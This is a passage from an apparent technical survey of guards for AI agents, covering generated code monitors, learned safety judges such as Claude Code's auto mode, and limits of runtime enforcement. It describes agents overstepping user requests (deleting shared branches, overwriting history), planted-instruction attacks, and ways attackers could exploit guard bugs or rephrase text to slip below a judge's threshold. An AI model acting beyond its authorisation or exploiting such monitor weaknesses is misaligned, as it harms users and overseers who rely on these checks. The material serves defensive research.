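For a robot, speed is another reason to generate code. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, is too slow to track a moving pan continuously, and it estimates distances and angles only roughly. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the model write a monitor for each step of a task, and the monitor then runs without calling the model again.

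In their example, a robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it to the stove without losing the lobster. GPT-4o receives the instruction and images from two cameras, then chooses the next subgoal and writes constraints in ordinary language. Throughout the movement, the robot must hold the handle, keep the lobster in the pan, and keep the pan level. At the end, the pan must be directly above the stove.

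A second model finds the objects and parts that each constraint mentions, and the software reduces them to points, lines and surfaces in three dimensions. It draws these shapes on the camera images with numbers beside them. GPT-4o reads the numbered images and writes a function that takes the positions of the shapes and reports whether something is wrong. For the lobster, the function would look roughly like this:

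```
if angle(pan_surface, horizontal) > 15 degrees:
    stop("the pan is tilting")
if distance(lobster, pan) > limit:
    stop("the lobster has left the pan")
```

The first check lets the robot prevent a failure by levelling the pan before the lobster slides out. The second detects a failure that has already happened, such as the lobster jumping out of the hot pan. A tracking program updates the positions as the robot moves. When a check fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o uses the reason for the failure to make a new plan. The function also receives past positions, so it can check that something has moved two centimetres or turned by 180 degrees, which is hard to establish by asking a model about a picture.

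Zhou and colleagues tested the system in three simulators and on real robots. Under severe disturbances, its success rate was 28.7% higher than that of the methods they compared it with, and it took 31.8% less time. These results are good evidence that fast generated checks help a robot recover from trouble, but only indirect evidence that GPT-4o chooses the right constraints, because a robot can finish a task even if its monitor misses a problem or stops it needlessly. The right constraint also depends on what the robot is carrying. The 15-degree tilt limit that Zhou and colleagues give as an example may work for a pan holding a lobster, but a full pan of soup would spill before reaching it.

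### How rules written in advance go wrong

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could write AgentSpec rules before deployment. They had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write rules for the same coding agent, household robot and self-driving car for which they had written rules by hand. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with their predicates. For the coding agent and the robot, it also included a tenth of the risky cases, and they tested the rules on the remaining cases.

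The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some misses came from rules that were too specific to the examples. For instance, a rule against deleting important configuration files might recognise only the files and directories named in the examples. The 87.26% can't be fairly compared with the hand-written rules' 91%, because the 91% counts only programs that the agent tried to run, whereas 87.26% matches 589 of the 675 instructions held back for testing.

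For the car, o1 wrote rules from six traffic requirements without seeing any examples. Its rules prevented violations in 5 of the 8 scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules prevented them in all 8. In two of the failures, the rule did not specify the right behaviour at a traffic light. In the third, o1 applied the 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. One of the successful rules was also rather crude, since it stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the hand-written version slowed it smoothly.

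The results for the robot are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the rules, which would mean that nearly all blocks were correct but the rules missed about 29% of hazards. The results table instead lists 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall, and the text defines the column the same way.

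The arithmetic supports the table. Wang and colleagues held back 225 of the 250 risky cases for testing, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, then 215 of their 303 blocks were correct, which is 70.96%. These counts are a reconstruction because the paper doesn't print them, and part of its discussion treats 70.96% as recall. The reconstruction suggests that Wang and colleagues swapped the labels for precision and recall, and that o1's rules missed few hazards but were wrong in about three of every ten blocks.

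The mistakes Wang and colleagues describe include rules that block safe actions and rules that allow unsafe ones. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. A rule about what may go on a hot stove allowed a kettle filled with wine. Another rule was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lighted candle, but it never checked whether the robot was holding one. Wang and colleagues recommend writing the original requirements more precisely, so people would still have to do part of the work.

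### Compiling a policy document

A company policy is longer than a list of one-line guidelines, and it seldom states which tools each rule affects. Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM translate the policy into guard code in two stages, so that an expert can check the work between them. They tested this on the airline policy from τ-bench, which allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a customer with an economy ticket needs travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.

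In the first stage, a model links each passage to the tools it restricts. All three rules belong to the function `cancel_reservation`. For each group of rules, the model copies the supporting text and writes examples of requests that comply with the rules or violate them. A request to cancel an economy booking made 18 hours ago complies, while a request after 36 hours without insurance doesn't. An expert in the airline's rules can correct this material without reading any code.

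In the second stage, a model turns the examples into tests and then writes a guard for each tool. It revises each guard until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. The guards also have to work with the airline's data types and tool definitions, which take up more than 800 lines of code. If a guard rejects a call, the agent has to revise its plan.

Zwerdling and colleagues compared the first stage's output with a mapping they had made by hand for the airline's 14 tools. With GPT-4o, 88% of the passages linked to a tool were correct, but the model found only 77% of the passages it should have. The missing passages matter more, because an expert can delete a wrong one on sight but has to reread the document to notice a missing one. Adding irrelevant retail policies after the airline's policy lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.65. When the airline's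 policy came last, F1 fell only to 0.71.

For the second stage, Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand, covering the six tools that change data. The best guards, written by GPT-4.1, passed an average of 82% of the tests when built from the hand-made mapping and 75% when built from the automatic one. For the worst tool, the rate was 54%. Guards failed more often on permitted requests than on violations, which they attribute to invented code that stopped guards from running to the end. They describe their results as preliminary. Newer models would probably write better code, but an airline could hardly have used these guards without checking them.

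The hand-written tests were necessary because the model bases its tests on its own interpretation of the policy. If it interpreted "within 24 hours of booking" as 24 hours before departure, the examples, tests and code would all contain the same mistake, and the guard would pass every test the model wrote.

A correct translation can still fail if the guard lacks the information it needs. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a preprint that proposes a learned judge for the same tasks, objects that these guards have no access to the chat history. If so, they can't tell whether the customer confirmed the cancellation, because that happens in the chat.

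Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, already offers this method in a component called *Policies (Beta)*, which generates guard code from written policies and stores it for later runs. In Langflow's example, which uses a clinic's discount policy, the developer can read and edit the code and must approve it before the guard takes effect.

### What a proof covers

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that covers every input the guard is supposed to handle. It starts with a request in ordinary language, for example that the agent must not send email to addresses outside the company. A model writes a policy function in Python and, separately, constraints on that function. These constraints are preconditions, which describe the inputs the function may receive, and postconditions, which describe what must be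 true when it finishes.

A model then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. For the email rule, it might ask whether a subsidiary's addresses count as company addresses. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible answer itself. After a round of generated tests, Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove the statement

`{C_pre} p {C_post}`

A successful proof means that if the inputs to the function `p` satisfy the preconditions, `p` will finish and the postconditions will then be true. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the function or the constraints. The loop stops when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of attempts.

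The proof therefore establishes that the function agrees with the constraints, but a model wrote both. Take the rule that the payments assistant may send at most $500 a day to any one recipient, and suppose the model overlooks "a day":

```
constraint   the function returns True exactly when amount <= 500
code         return amount <= 500
```

The code satisfies the constraint, so the proof would succeed, and the guard would let the assistant send Dana another $80 after the $450 it had already paid her. The code and the constraints aren't fully independent either, because in later rounds the model that writes the constraints also receives the previous version of the code. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the constraints express what the user meant.

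The proof also assumes that the function receives true facts. At each decision, VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the function's arguments from the agent's inputs, outputs and other context, rather than reading them from the system's records, so it is not purely a code guard at run time. An example in its prompt shows how this extraction can introduce an error. The text to analyse is a request to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", and the sample answer lists dona@example.com as the second recipient, although the text gives no address for her. If the agent had used a private address for Dona, a correct function would have approved the invented address instead.

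Experiments with VeriGuard do not show how much the formal proof adds. On ASB, the attack benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used, 53.5% of attacks on an unguarded agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. Generating the policy function reduced this to about 10%, and the paper reports that the rate had reached 0% before the proof. The proof may matter for unusual inputs that this benchmark does not contain.

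On Mind2Web-SC, the finished guards with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations, but about 9% of their blocks were wrong. Miculicich and colleagues don't identify the cause of these errors. A proof could rule out only one possible cause, which is code that doesn't satisfy its constraints.

### Choosing rules from a menu and replaying them

In *MetaAct*, a preprint by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model fills in a short specification instead of writing code, and a fixed compiler turns the specification into a guard. The rules come from an agent's failures rather than from a policy document. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, an agent may have to select the thermometer before selecting the object it wants to test, and the wrong order can end the game at once. The model reads logs of failed and successful runs and picks from six types of rule.

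| Rule type | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | Requires one action before another |
| `no_op_repeat` | Blocks an action that has just changed nothing |
| `idempotence_block` | Blocks an option whose effect is already in place |
| `revisit_block` | Blocks a return to a place visited since a given action |
| `generic_deref` | Replaces a vague term such as "the substance" with the object the goal implies |
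| `relevance_filter` | Limits an action to objects drawn from the goal |

The model fills in the details from a second menu, which lists functions that read the goal, and adds a message for the agent. The compiler rejects any combination that doesn't fit together. This design prevents many programming errors but limits what a rule can express. For example, `ordered_once` could require the shop's agent to look up a customer before it opens an order, but none of the six types can add up a day's transfers.

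Each guard then has to pass a test on old logs. Since a guard of this kind always gives the same answer, a program can go through past actions and compute which ones it would have blocked, without running the agent again. Zhao and colleagues accept a guard *g* if it meets three conditions:

```
cov(g) = failed runs with at least one blocked action / all failed runs   >= 0.30
eff(g) = effective actions blocked / all effective actions                <= 0.15
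ok(g)  = share of actions blocked in successful runs                      <= 0.10
```

An effective action is one that changed what the agent observed. The second condition counts such actions in successful runs and in failed runs that still scored reasonably well. If a guard fails the test, the model receives the actions the guard wrongly blocked or missed and proposes a new specification. It gets at most three rounds.

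Replay provides evidence that doesn't come from the model's own reading of the rule. In an early trial, the model saw only failed runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. On ScienceWorld, guards that passed replay had a harmful-blocking rate of 6.5% on new logs, compared with 23.1% for guards that failed.

Zhao and colleagues' main result is that the share of runs with a violation fell from 70% to 0% on ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% on WebShop. They counted violations with the generated guards themselves, so figures near zero were almost guaranteed. The task scores, which are better evidence, rose by about 10 points on ScienceWorld and 8 on WebShop, while putting the same rules into the agent's prompt brought no reliable improvement.

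Zhao and colleagues also ran AgentSpec with rules that a model had written and nobody had tested by replay. The agent succeeded on 34% of household tasks in a text simulator, compared with 85% for a standard agent without a guard, and it completed no tasks on WebShop. Zhao and colleagues developed a competing system, and they don't report how many of the failures false blocks caused. But the results fit the earlier finding that o1's rules for the robot blocked too much.

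The translation is still hard with MetaAct's restrictions. MetaAct produced guards for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 types of task. In 71% of rejections, the proposed guard blocked nothing in the failed runs, so the model had described a problem but chosen a rule that never applied to it. Zhao and colleagues added `revisit_block` because many rejected proposals concerned agents that left the right place, but the number of task types with a guard didn't rise. Relaxing the coverage condition didn't help either. They conclude that the hard part is turning a diagnosis in words into a specification that catches the recorded failure.

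Replay also works only if the agent obeyed the rules in the runs logged as successes. This is mostly a safe assumption in a science game, but a customer-service agent may satisfy a customer by granting a refund that the policy forbids. If that run is logged as a success, a guard that correctly blocks the refund will appear to have made a false block.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a preprint, describes a system with a related problem. The system combines generated code with questions for a learned judge, and it drops a question if the judge confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, without checking whether those calls were violations. For the airline policy, it dropped 17 of 86 questions. This filter removes questions that the judge can't answer well from the evidence, but it could also remove a sound question about a rule that agents often break.

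### Catching a misread rule

Some mistranslations follow a pattern that a better prompt can prevent. *Think Before You Act* gives an example from telephone support, where the agent must try certain steps, such as enabling roaming, before it gives up. The model translated the roaming step into a check that passes if roaming is on or the user isn't travelling, so the check could pass when nobody had asked the user about travel. With an added instruction to treat a condition as unresolved if nobody has discussed it, the model produced a separate step to ask whether the user is travelling.

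Other errors depend on what a particular organisation meant, so no general instruction will prevent them. Errors can enter at several points, and the available checks cover some of these points better than others.

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a rule | The guard never checks whether the user has revoked access | A person who compares the policy with the list of rules |
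| The model misreads a rule | A daily cap becomes a cap on each transfer | A reviewer or independent tests, or replay if the logs contain such a case |
| The code departs from the rule as the model stated it | The guard blocks a transfer that exactly reaches the cap | Generated tests or a proof |
| The code receives false facts | A model supplies an address that the agent did not use | A comparison with the actual call and the stored records |

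Generated tests and proofs help mainly with the third kind of error. To catch the first two, somebody has to compare the translation with the original policy, and the designs of Zwerdling and colleagues and of Miculicich and colleagues both allow for this. Reviewing a short list of rules with examples is much less work than writing the guard. However, it is unclear how many errors reviewers would catch, and a rule that is missing from the list is easy to overlook.

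People make these mistakes too, as the gap in Agent-C's gift-card rule showed. Zhao and colleagues compared their generated guards with hand-written ones, and average task scores differed by about one point on both ScienceWorld and WebShop. But the uncertainty on ScienceWorld runs from 13 points worse to 14 points better, so the comparison can't show that the two are equally good.

When stored code mistranslates a rule, one correction fixes it for every later call. For example, a reviewer might find that the guard treats the daily cap as a cap on each transfer. GuardAgent lacks this advantage because it writes new code for each request. But the stored guard will repeat the error until somebody finds it, and an attacker who notices it first can make the assistant send $500 to the same recipient repeatedly until the account is empty.

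## The case for learned judges

A code guard works only if a person or a model can turn the policy into conditions that a program can compute. Some agent mistakes are hard to describe that way. In one incident, a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, as Anthropic points out in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The same command would have been fine if the user had wanted the shared branches gone, so a guard has to decide what the four-word request authorised.

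People who build learned judges argue that many rules are hard to check with code. Whether an email reveals an illness depends on what its sentences mean, and whether a deletion is permitted may depend on what the user intended. A language model can apply such rules when they are written in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them into code.

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. For example, AgentSpec's rule about unknown web addresses might miss an address that a program assembles as it runs. Anthropic instructs its judge to consider what a script would do when it runs, including any command the script assembles. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) object in *ToolSafe* that even GuardAgent, which writes new code for each request, covers only scenarios for which somebody has specified rules.

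A judge can also read the whole trajectory. According to *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), some failures show up only after several tool calls, so rules that check a single point in the run can miss them. Code with a reliable log can also connect several calls, as the daily cap on transfers showed, but only if somebody anticipated the connection. An agent might read a confidential salary file and, twenty steps later, post a reworded version on a public page. A judge that reads both steps could flag this without a rule about salary files.

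### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose the user of the email assistant runs a furniture shop and asks it to tell a courier, who isn't on the approved list, how to deliver Mr Hale's armchair. The assistant looks up the order, finds some notes on the account, and proposes an email with the sentence "Please take it upstairs for him, as he's still getting used to the new leg." This tells the courier that Mr Hale has lost a leg, but it contains no diagnosis, drug name or other term that a privacy filter would normally list. Adding "leg" to the list would catch this email, but it would also flag most of the shop's emails about tables.

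The judge receives text roughly like this:

```
policy     Never email personal data to anyone off the approved list.
request    Tell the courier how to deliver Mr Hale's armchair.
so far     Looked up the order and the notes on the account.
proposed   send_email(to="courier", body="... the new leg.")
question   Does the proposed call violate the policy? Answer yes or no.
```

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. The guard can therefore read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without waiting for the model to write anything, and combine them into a score:

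`score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))`

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the score is 0.90. The guard then compares the score with a threshold, which is how Ray defines a judge's verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the email.

The choice of threshold matters because scores for permitted and forbidden calls overlap. These scores are invented:

| Sentence in the email to the courier | Personal data? | Score |
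|---|---|---|
| "He's still getting used to the new leg." | Yes | 0.90 |
| "Careful with the old girl, she's had a leg replaced." (the armchair) | No | 0.45 |
| "Come after his Tuesday session at the clinic." | Yes | 0.40 |
| "Please ring the bell twice." | No | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses the sentence about the clinic. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches it but also blocks the warning about the armchair, and no threshold gets all four right. The shop has to choose which mistake to accept unless it finds a judge that separates the two kinds of email better.

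Many judges write an analysis and then a verdict, but no score. The operator can still make them stricter, for example by telling them to block when in doubt or by treating a "controversial" rating as unsafe.

A general-purpose model can act as a judge with only a prompt. Training a model as a judge requires examples labelled with the correct answer. People or other models can label recorded actions. Developers can also choose a label first, such as "unsafe", and have a model write a run that fits it.

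### From conversations to actions

Many of these systems follow the approach of Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023. The team trained a general language model to classify users' prompts and a chatbot's replies under safety categories that an operator could adapt. Llama Guard was built for conversation, and later versions do poorly on records of agent runs. *AgentDoG* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 500 runs, 250 of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 17 of the unsafe runs and Llama Guard 4 flagged 41, though neither flagged a safe one. The models often missed an unsafe step in the middle of a run.

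Meta's LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the agent itself. One part scans incoming text for attacks. The other, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning and ends the run if it detects signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. Mou and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini as the model behind AlignmentCheck, using a prompt with a few examples and no special training. For an agent running on GPT-4o, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 56% to 3% on AgentDojo and from 80% to 19% on ASB. These figures measure only successful attacks, with both parts running, so they don't give a miss rate or a false-block rate for AlignmentCheck.

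Mou and colleagues' own judge, TS-Guard, decides on one tool call at a time, before the call runs. To get training data, they ran agents on tasks from existing safety benchmarks and labelled 2,193 of the resulting calls as safe, controversial or unsafe. They also labelled whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was connected to a planted instruction. TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then answers all three questions. During training, it earned a reward of

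`1 − (wrong on request + wrong on attack + wrong on safety) / 3`

where each term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Judges trained on all three answers raised fewer false alarms than judges trained on the safety rating alone. A likely reason is that the extra questions separate a call that follows a planted instruction from a harmless call that merely comes after one.

General-purpose models often fail to make this distinction. On calls from AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught every violation but also flagged about 62% of the permitted calls. Mou and colleagues found that several judges called a harmless action unsafe just because the history contained a planted instruction.

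Liu and colleagues trained a judge, AgentDoG, that reads a complete run and marks it unsafe if any step was unsafe. Its training data is synthetic. For each run, a program picks one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 ways for the agent to fail and one of 10 kinds of harm, and sets whether the agent will handle the danger properly. Language models then write the user's request, the tools' outputs and the agent's actions to fit, so the label exists before the run is written. Automatic checks discard about half of the runs, many because the text doesn't match the label or has a broken structure. The process produced more than 100,000 runs before filtering, using about 10,000 tools.

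Liu and colleagues tested AgentDoG on ATBench, the set of 500 runs on which Llama Guard did poorly. They made this set the same way as the training data, but with tools that don't appear in that data. Four language models voted on the labels, and people reviewed the 227 runs on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the others. *AgentDoG 1.5*, from the same laboratory in Shanghai, later used a new version of ATBench with 1,000 runs.

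The false-block rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and size of each test set. For judges that read a complete run, a false block means the judge flagged a safe run. TS-Guard's "controversial" calls count as violations.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | AgentHarm, 731 calls | 85% | 3% | 46% |
| TS-Guard | ASB, 5,237 calls | 95% | 6% | 4% |
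| TS-Guard | AgentDojo, 1,220 calls | 92% | 11% | 7% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | First ATBench, 500 runs | 93% | 4% | 10% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | New ATBench, 1,000 runs | 64% | 11% | 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters | New ATBench, 1,000 runs | 72% | 20% | 35% |

TS-Guard's best result is on ASB, which also supplied most of its training calls, although from other subject areas. AgentDojo is a fairer test because it supplied none of them. But 29% of the AgentDojo test calls were violations, and if violations were rarer, false blocks would make up a larger share of all blocks. If 50 calls in 1,000 broke the policy, TS-Guard would block about 45 violations and 70 permitted calls at the same detection and false-block rates.

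AgentDoG's fall from 93% to 64% is a strong reason to distrust a judge's score when the test data was made in a similar way to its training data. Runs in the two versions of ATBench have almost the same average length, so length doesn't explain the fall. The new version also isn't harder for every model, because Gemini 3 Flash scored about 76% on both. GPT-5.2, one of the four models that had voted on the first version's labels, dropped from 90% to 69%. The first version may have given higher scores to judges that shared its labellers' habits, though neither paper tests this.

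### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic has published error rates for a judge that people use daily at work. Before "auto mode", Claude Code by default asked users for permission to run a command or change a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that after a while they stopped paying close attention. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In this mode, fixed rules first let through low-risk actions, such as reading files, and a judge running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves or refuses the rest in the user's place.

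Its prompt contains more than twenty plain-language rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the organisation, and a few exceptions. Users can edit these and list the servers they trust. The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting consent. For instance, "can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise the agent to change anything.

The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the judge to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a deletion. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, examines the agent's reasoning. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because they could contain planted instructions. When it left all this text in, the judge got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing the judge only the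 tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design also hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

Anthropic's judge works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a single-token yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the result is to block, the same model gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the reasoning stage runs only occasionally.

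| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but then treated something the user said as permission. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the judge took this to cover overwriting the project's history.

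The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The 0.4% is based on a much larger sample of 10,000 calls, but if those include calls that the fixed rules allow automatically, the rate among calls that the judge checks must be higher. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one denial, correct or mistaken, in roughly 10% of its sessions.

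Anthropic's strongest reply to the miss rate is that people do worse. In a test that Anthropic reported when it made auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the commands. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they refused only six that auto mode let through. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose database was at risk. Still, the result makes it hard to treat human approval as a reliable check, though Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

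BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a less favourable result. The test's 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how much a request could affect and how damaging a mistake would be. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Fixed rules account for some of the misses, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions of the type that goes to the judge. BestHub's account is second-hand, and a Claude model assigned the labels with people checking them, so this result deserves less weight than Anthropic's detailed report. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a judge's miss rate depends heavily on how the testers choose the dangerous actions.

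### Time, wording and reasons

Judges are slower than code. AgentSpec's predicates took a few milliseconds, whereas a judge needs a model call for each action, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a long task. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that its 4-billion-parameter judge produced its first token in under half a second on average, but the judge writes an analysis before giving its verdict. In one test, it took 0.29 seconds to start and then wrote 409 tokens at 0.021 seconds each, or almost nine seconds per verdict. At that speed, checking a hundred actions would add nearly fifteen minutes.

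One answer is to check less often. The guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* reads the run once, just before the agent sends its final reply. On 260 attempts to extract an agent's hidden instructions, this reduced the number of replies that leaked them from 109 to 70. A check this late can still prevent a leak, because the harm is in the reply itself. It would not have helped Mr Hale, because the courier would already have the email.

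Smaller judges cost less per check. The *AgentDoG 1.5* models have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on only about 1,000 examples. To select these, the developers had GPT-5.4 write an explanation for each example in a larger pool, estimated how each example would change the model's parameters, and kept those that would push it most strongly towards recognising a danger. A 4-billion-parameter variant that also learned to name the type of risk scored 78% on the new ATBench, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 74%. The smallest model scored only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

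A judge can also assess a call without generating text. *Think Before You Act* uses Kev, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt once and returns a probability for each possible answer to a set of fixed questions, so ten questions about a call take no more passes through the model than one. Code first computes what it can from the tools' records, such as dates and amounts, and Kev answers only the questions that depend on the conversation.

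The verdicts can also change with the wording. The two stages of Anthropic's judge differ only in the final instruction and the reasoning it asks for, yet the first blocks about twenty times as many permitted calls. An attacker who can influence the text could exploit this sensitivity, for example by making a sentence such as "he's still getting used to the new leg" vaguer until its score falls below the threshold, while keeping it clear enough for the courier to understand. Removing the agent's explanations and the tool outputs makes the judge harder to manipulate, but the text of the call has to stay because the judge must assess it.

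The cause of a judge's mistake is hard to find, whereas an auditor can trace a wrong block by AgentSpec to a line of code. A judge may supply a fluent explanation, but the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues trained separate versions of AgentDoG to diagnose unsafe runs. The best version identified the source of the risk in 82% of cases, but how the agent had failed in only 32%, compared with 22% for the best general-purpose model.

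Liu and colleagues also propose a method for tracing an agent's action to particular sentences in the record. It measures how much less likely the action becomes when a sentence is removed, and how likely the action is with that sentence alone. In one example, an agent that screens job applications schedules an interview after reading a CV, and the method picks out a planted line claiming that the CV has already passed an automatic check. The evidence consists of a few such cases. The method shows what may have led the agent to act, but it doesn't explain why the judge allowed or blocked the action.

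Supporters of judges don't claim that the scores are exact, and some set the threshold to suit the quality of the evidence. *Think Before You Act* counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. It acknowledges that these probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so the operator has to test whether events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. When the developers tested a check for agents that give up on airline customers too early, it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in runs that had otherwise solved the task, and they switched it off.

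An operator can also use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a set limit. This requires many real violations, which are rare in ordinary use. With only 52 violations, the number Anthropic had, a threshold meant to miss at most 5% would depend on the scores of two or three actions.

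## Which policies a guard can enforce, and with what error

No guard can enforce every policy, however good its code or its judge, because it has to decide before the run is over. Schneider worked out this limit for monitors that watch a program and can intervene only by stopping it. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but not of what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every violation occurs at a definite point in the run and can't be repaired by any later step.

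The daily cap on the assistant's transfers is a safety property. Once Dana has received $530 against a cap of $500, the assistant has broken the rule, and no later action can undo that. Schneider contrasts rules like this with a promise that every customer who pays will eventually get the service. If a customer paid a week ago and has received nothing, the seller may still deliver tomorrow, so the violation is never certain. A monitor can block every other action by the seller's program until it delivers, but the program can then do nothing, and stopping it won't produce the service either.

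A promise to do something becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, since a run that misses the deadline has broken the rule, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. For the same reason, a guard can't make an agent answer a customer within an hour by refusing its calls.

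A guard can't enforce other policies because a single run doesn't contain the evidence needed to check them. Suppose a confidential salary file must not influence an agent's public posts. The agent reads the file and then posts "The office closes at five on Friday." Whether the file influenced the post depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, which the guard can't determine from the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no public posts after reading the file, but this also blocks harmless posts. Labels like CaMeL's narrow the restriction to data that came from the file, but can still block a post that the file didn't affect.

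### A payment that needs a confirmation

A guard might enforce more policies if it could do more than refuse actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also hold actions back or insert new ones. They required that everything the monitor releases obey the policy (soundness) and that a run that already obeys the policy keep its meaning (transparency).

How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one reads the second requirement. On a strict reading, the monitor must release each action of an obedient run before it looks at the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that holding back and inserting actions then add nothing for a program that may act in any order, so the monitor can still enforce only safety properties. If it changes a run that looks bad so far, it can't pass that run through unchanged when the next action would have made it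 good.

The powers do help if the monitor may release something equivalent to the original run. In one of their examples, a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and the system treats an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. The monitor can therefore hold back the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated one follows, the user notices no difference, and if none does, the monitor has released nothing that breaks the rule. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to choose at the first login, before it could detect whether an authenticated one follows.

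Ray uses a similar example to show what a guard loses when actions are irreversible. The rule is that every payment is eventually confirmed. Consider two runs:

```
run A    pay, confirm         obeys the rule
run B    pay, nothing more    breaks the rule
```

Suppose a rule requires every payment to be followed by a confirmation, which arrives in run A but never in run B. The two runs are identical when the agent proposes the payment. If the guard allows the payment, the money is gone in run B without a confirmation. If the guard blocks the payment, it stops run A, which would have obeyed the rule. A better judge of payments wouldn't help because the runs differ only in what happens afterwards. Edit automata, which are monitors that can hold back and insert actions, avoid the problem by queuing the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

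An agent often can't work with such a queue, because it needs the result of one call before it chooses the next. If the confirmation is a receipt that the recipient sends once the money arrives, it will never come while the payment is held back. Ligatti and colleagues say the strict reading of transparency usually suits such interactive programs.

Operators can often change the rule instead. If the confirmation is the user's approval, the rule can require it before the payment, and "no payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property that code can check. If the confirmation has to come afterwards, a guard can refuse further payments while one is still unconfirmed. This leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time, but it doesn't ensure that the confirmation arrives. Agent-C has the same limitation with open files.

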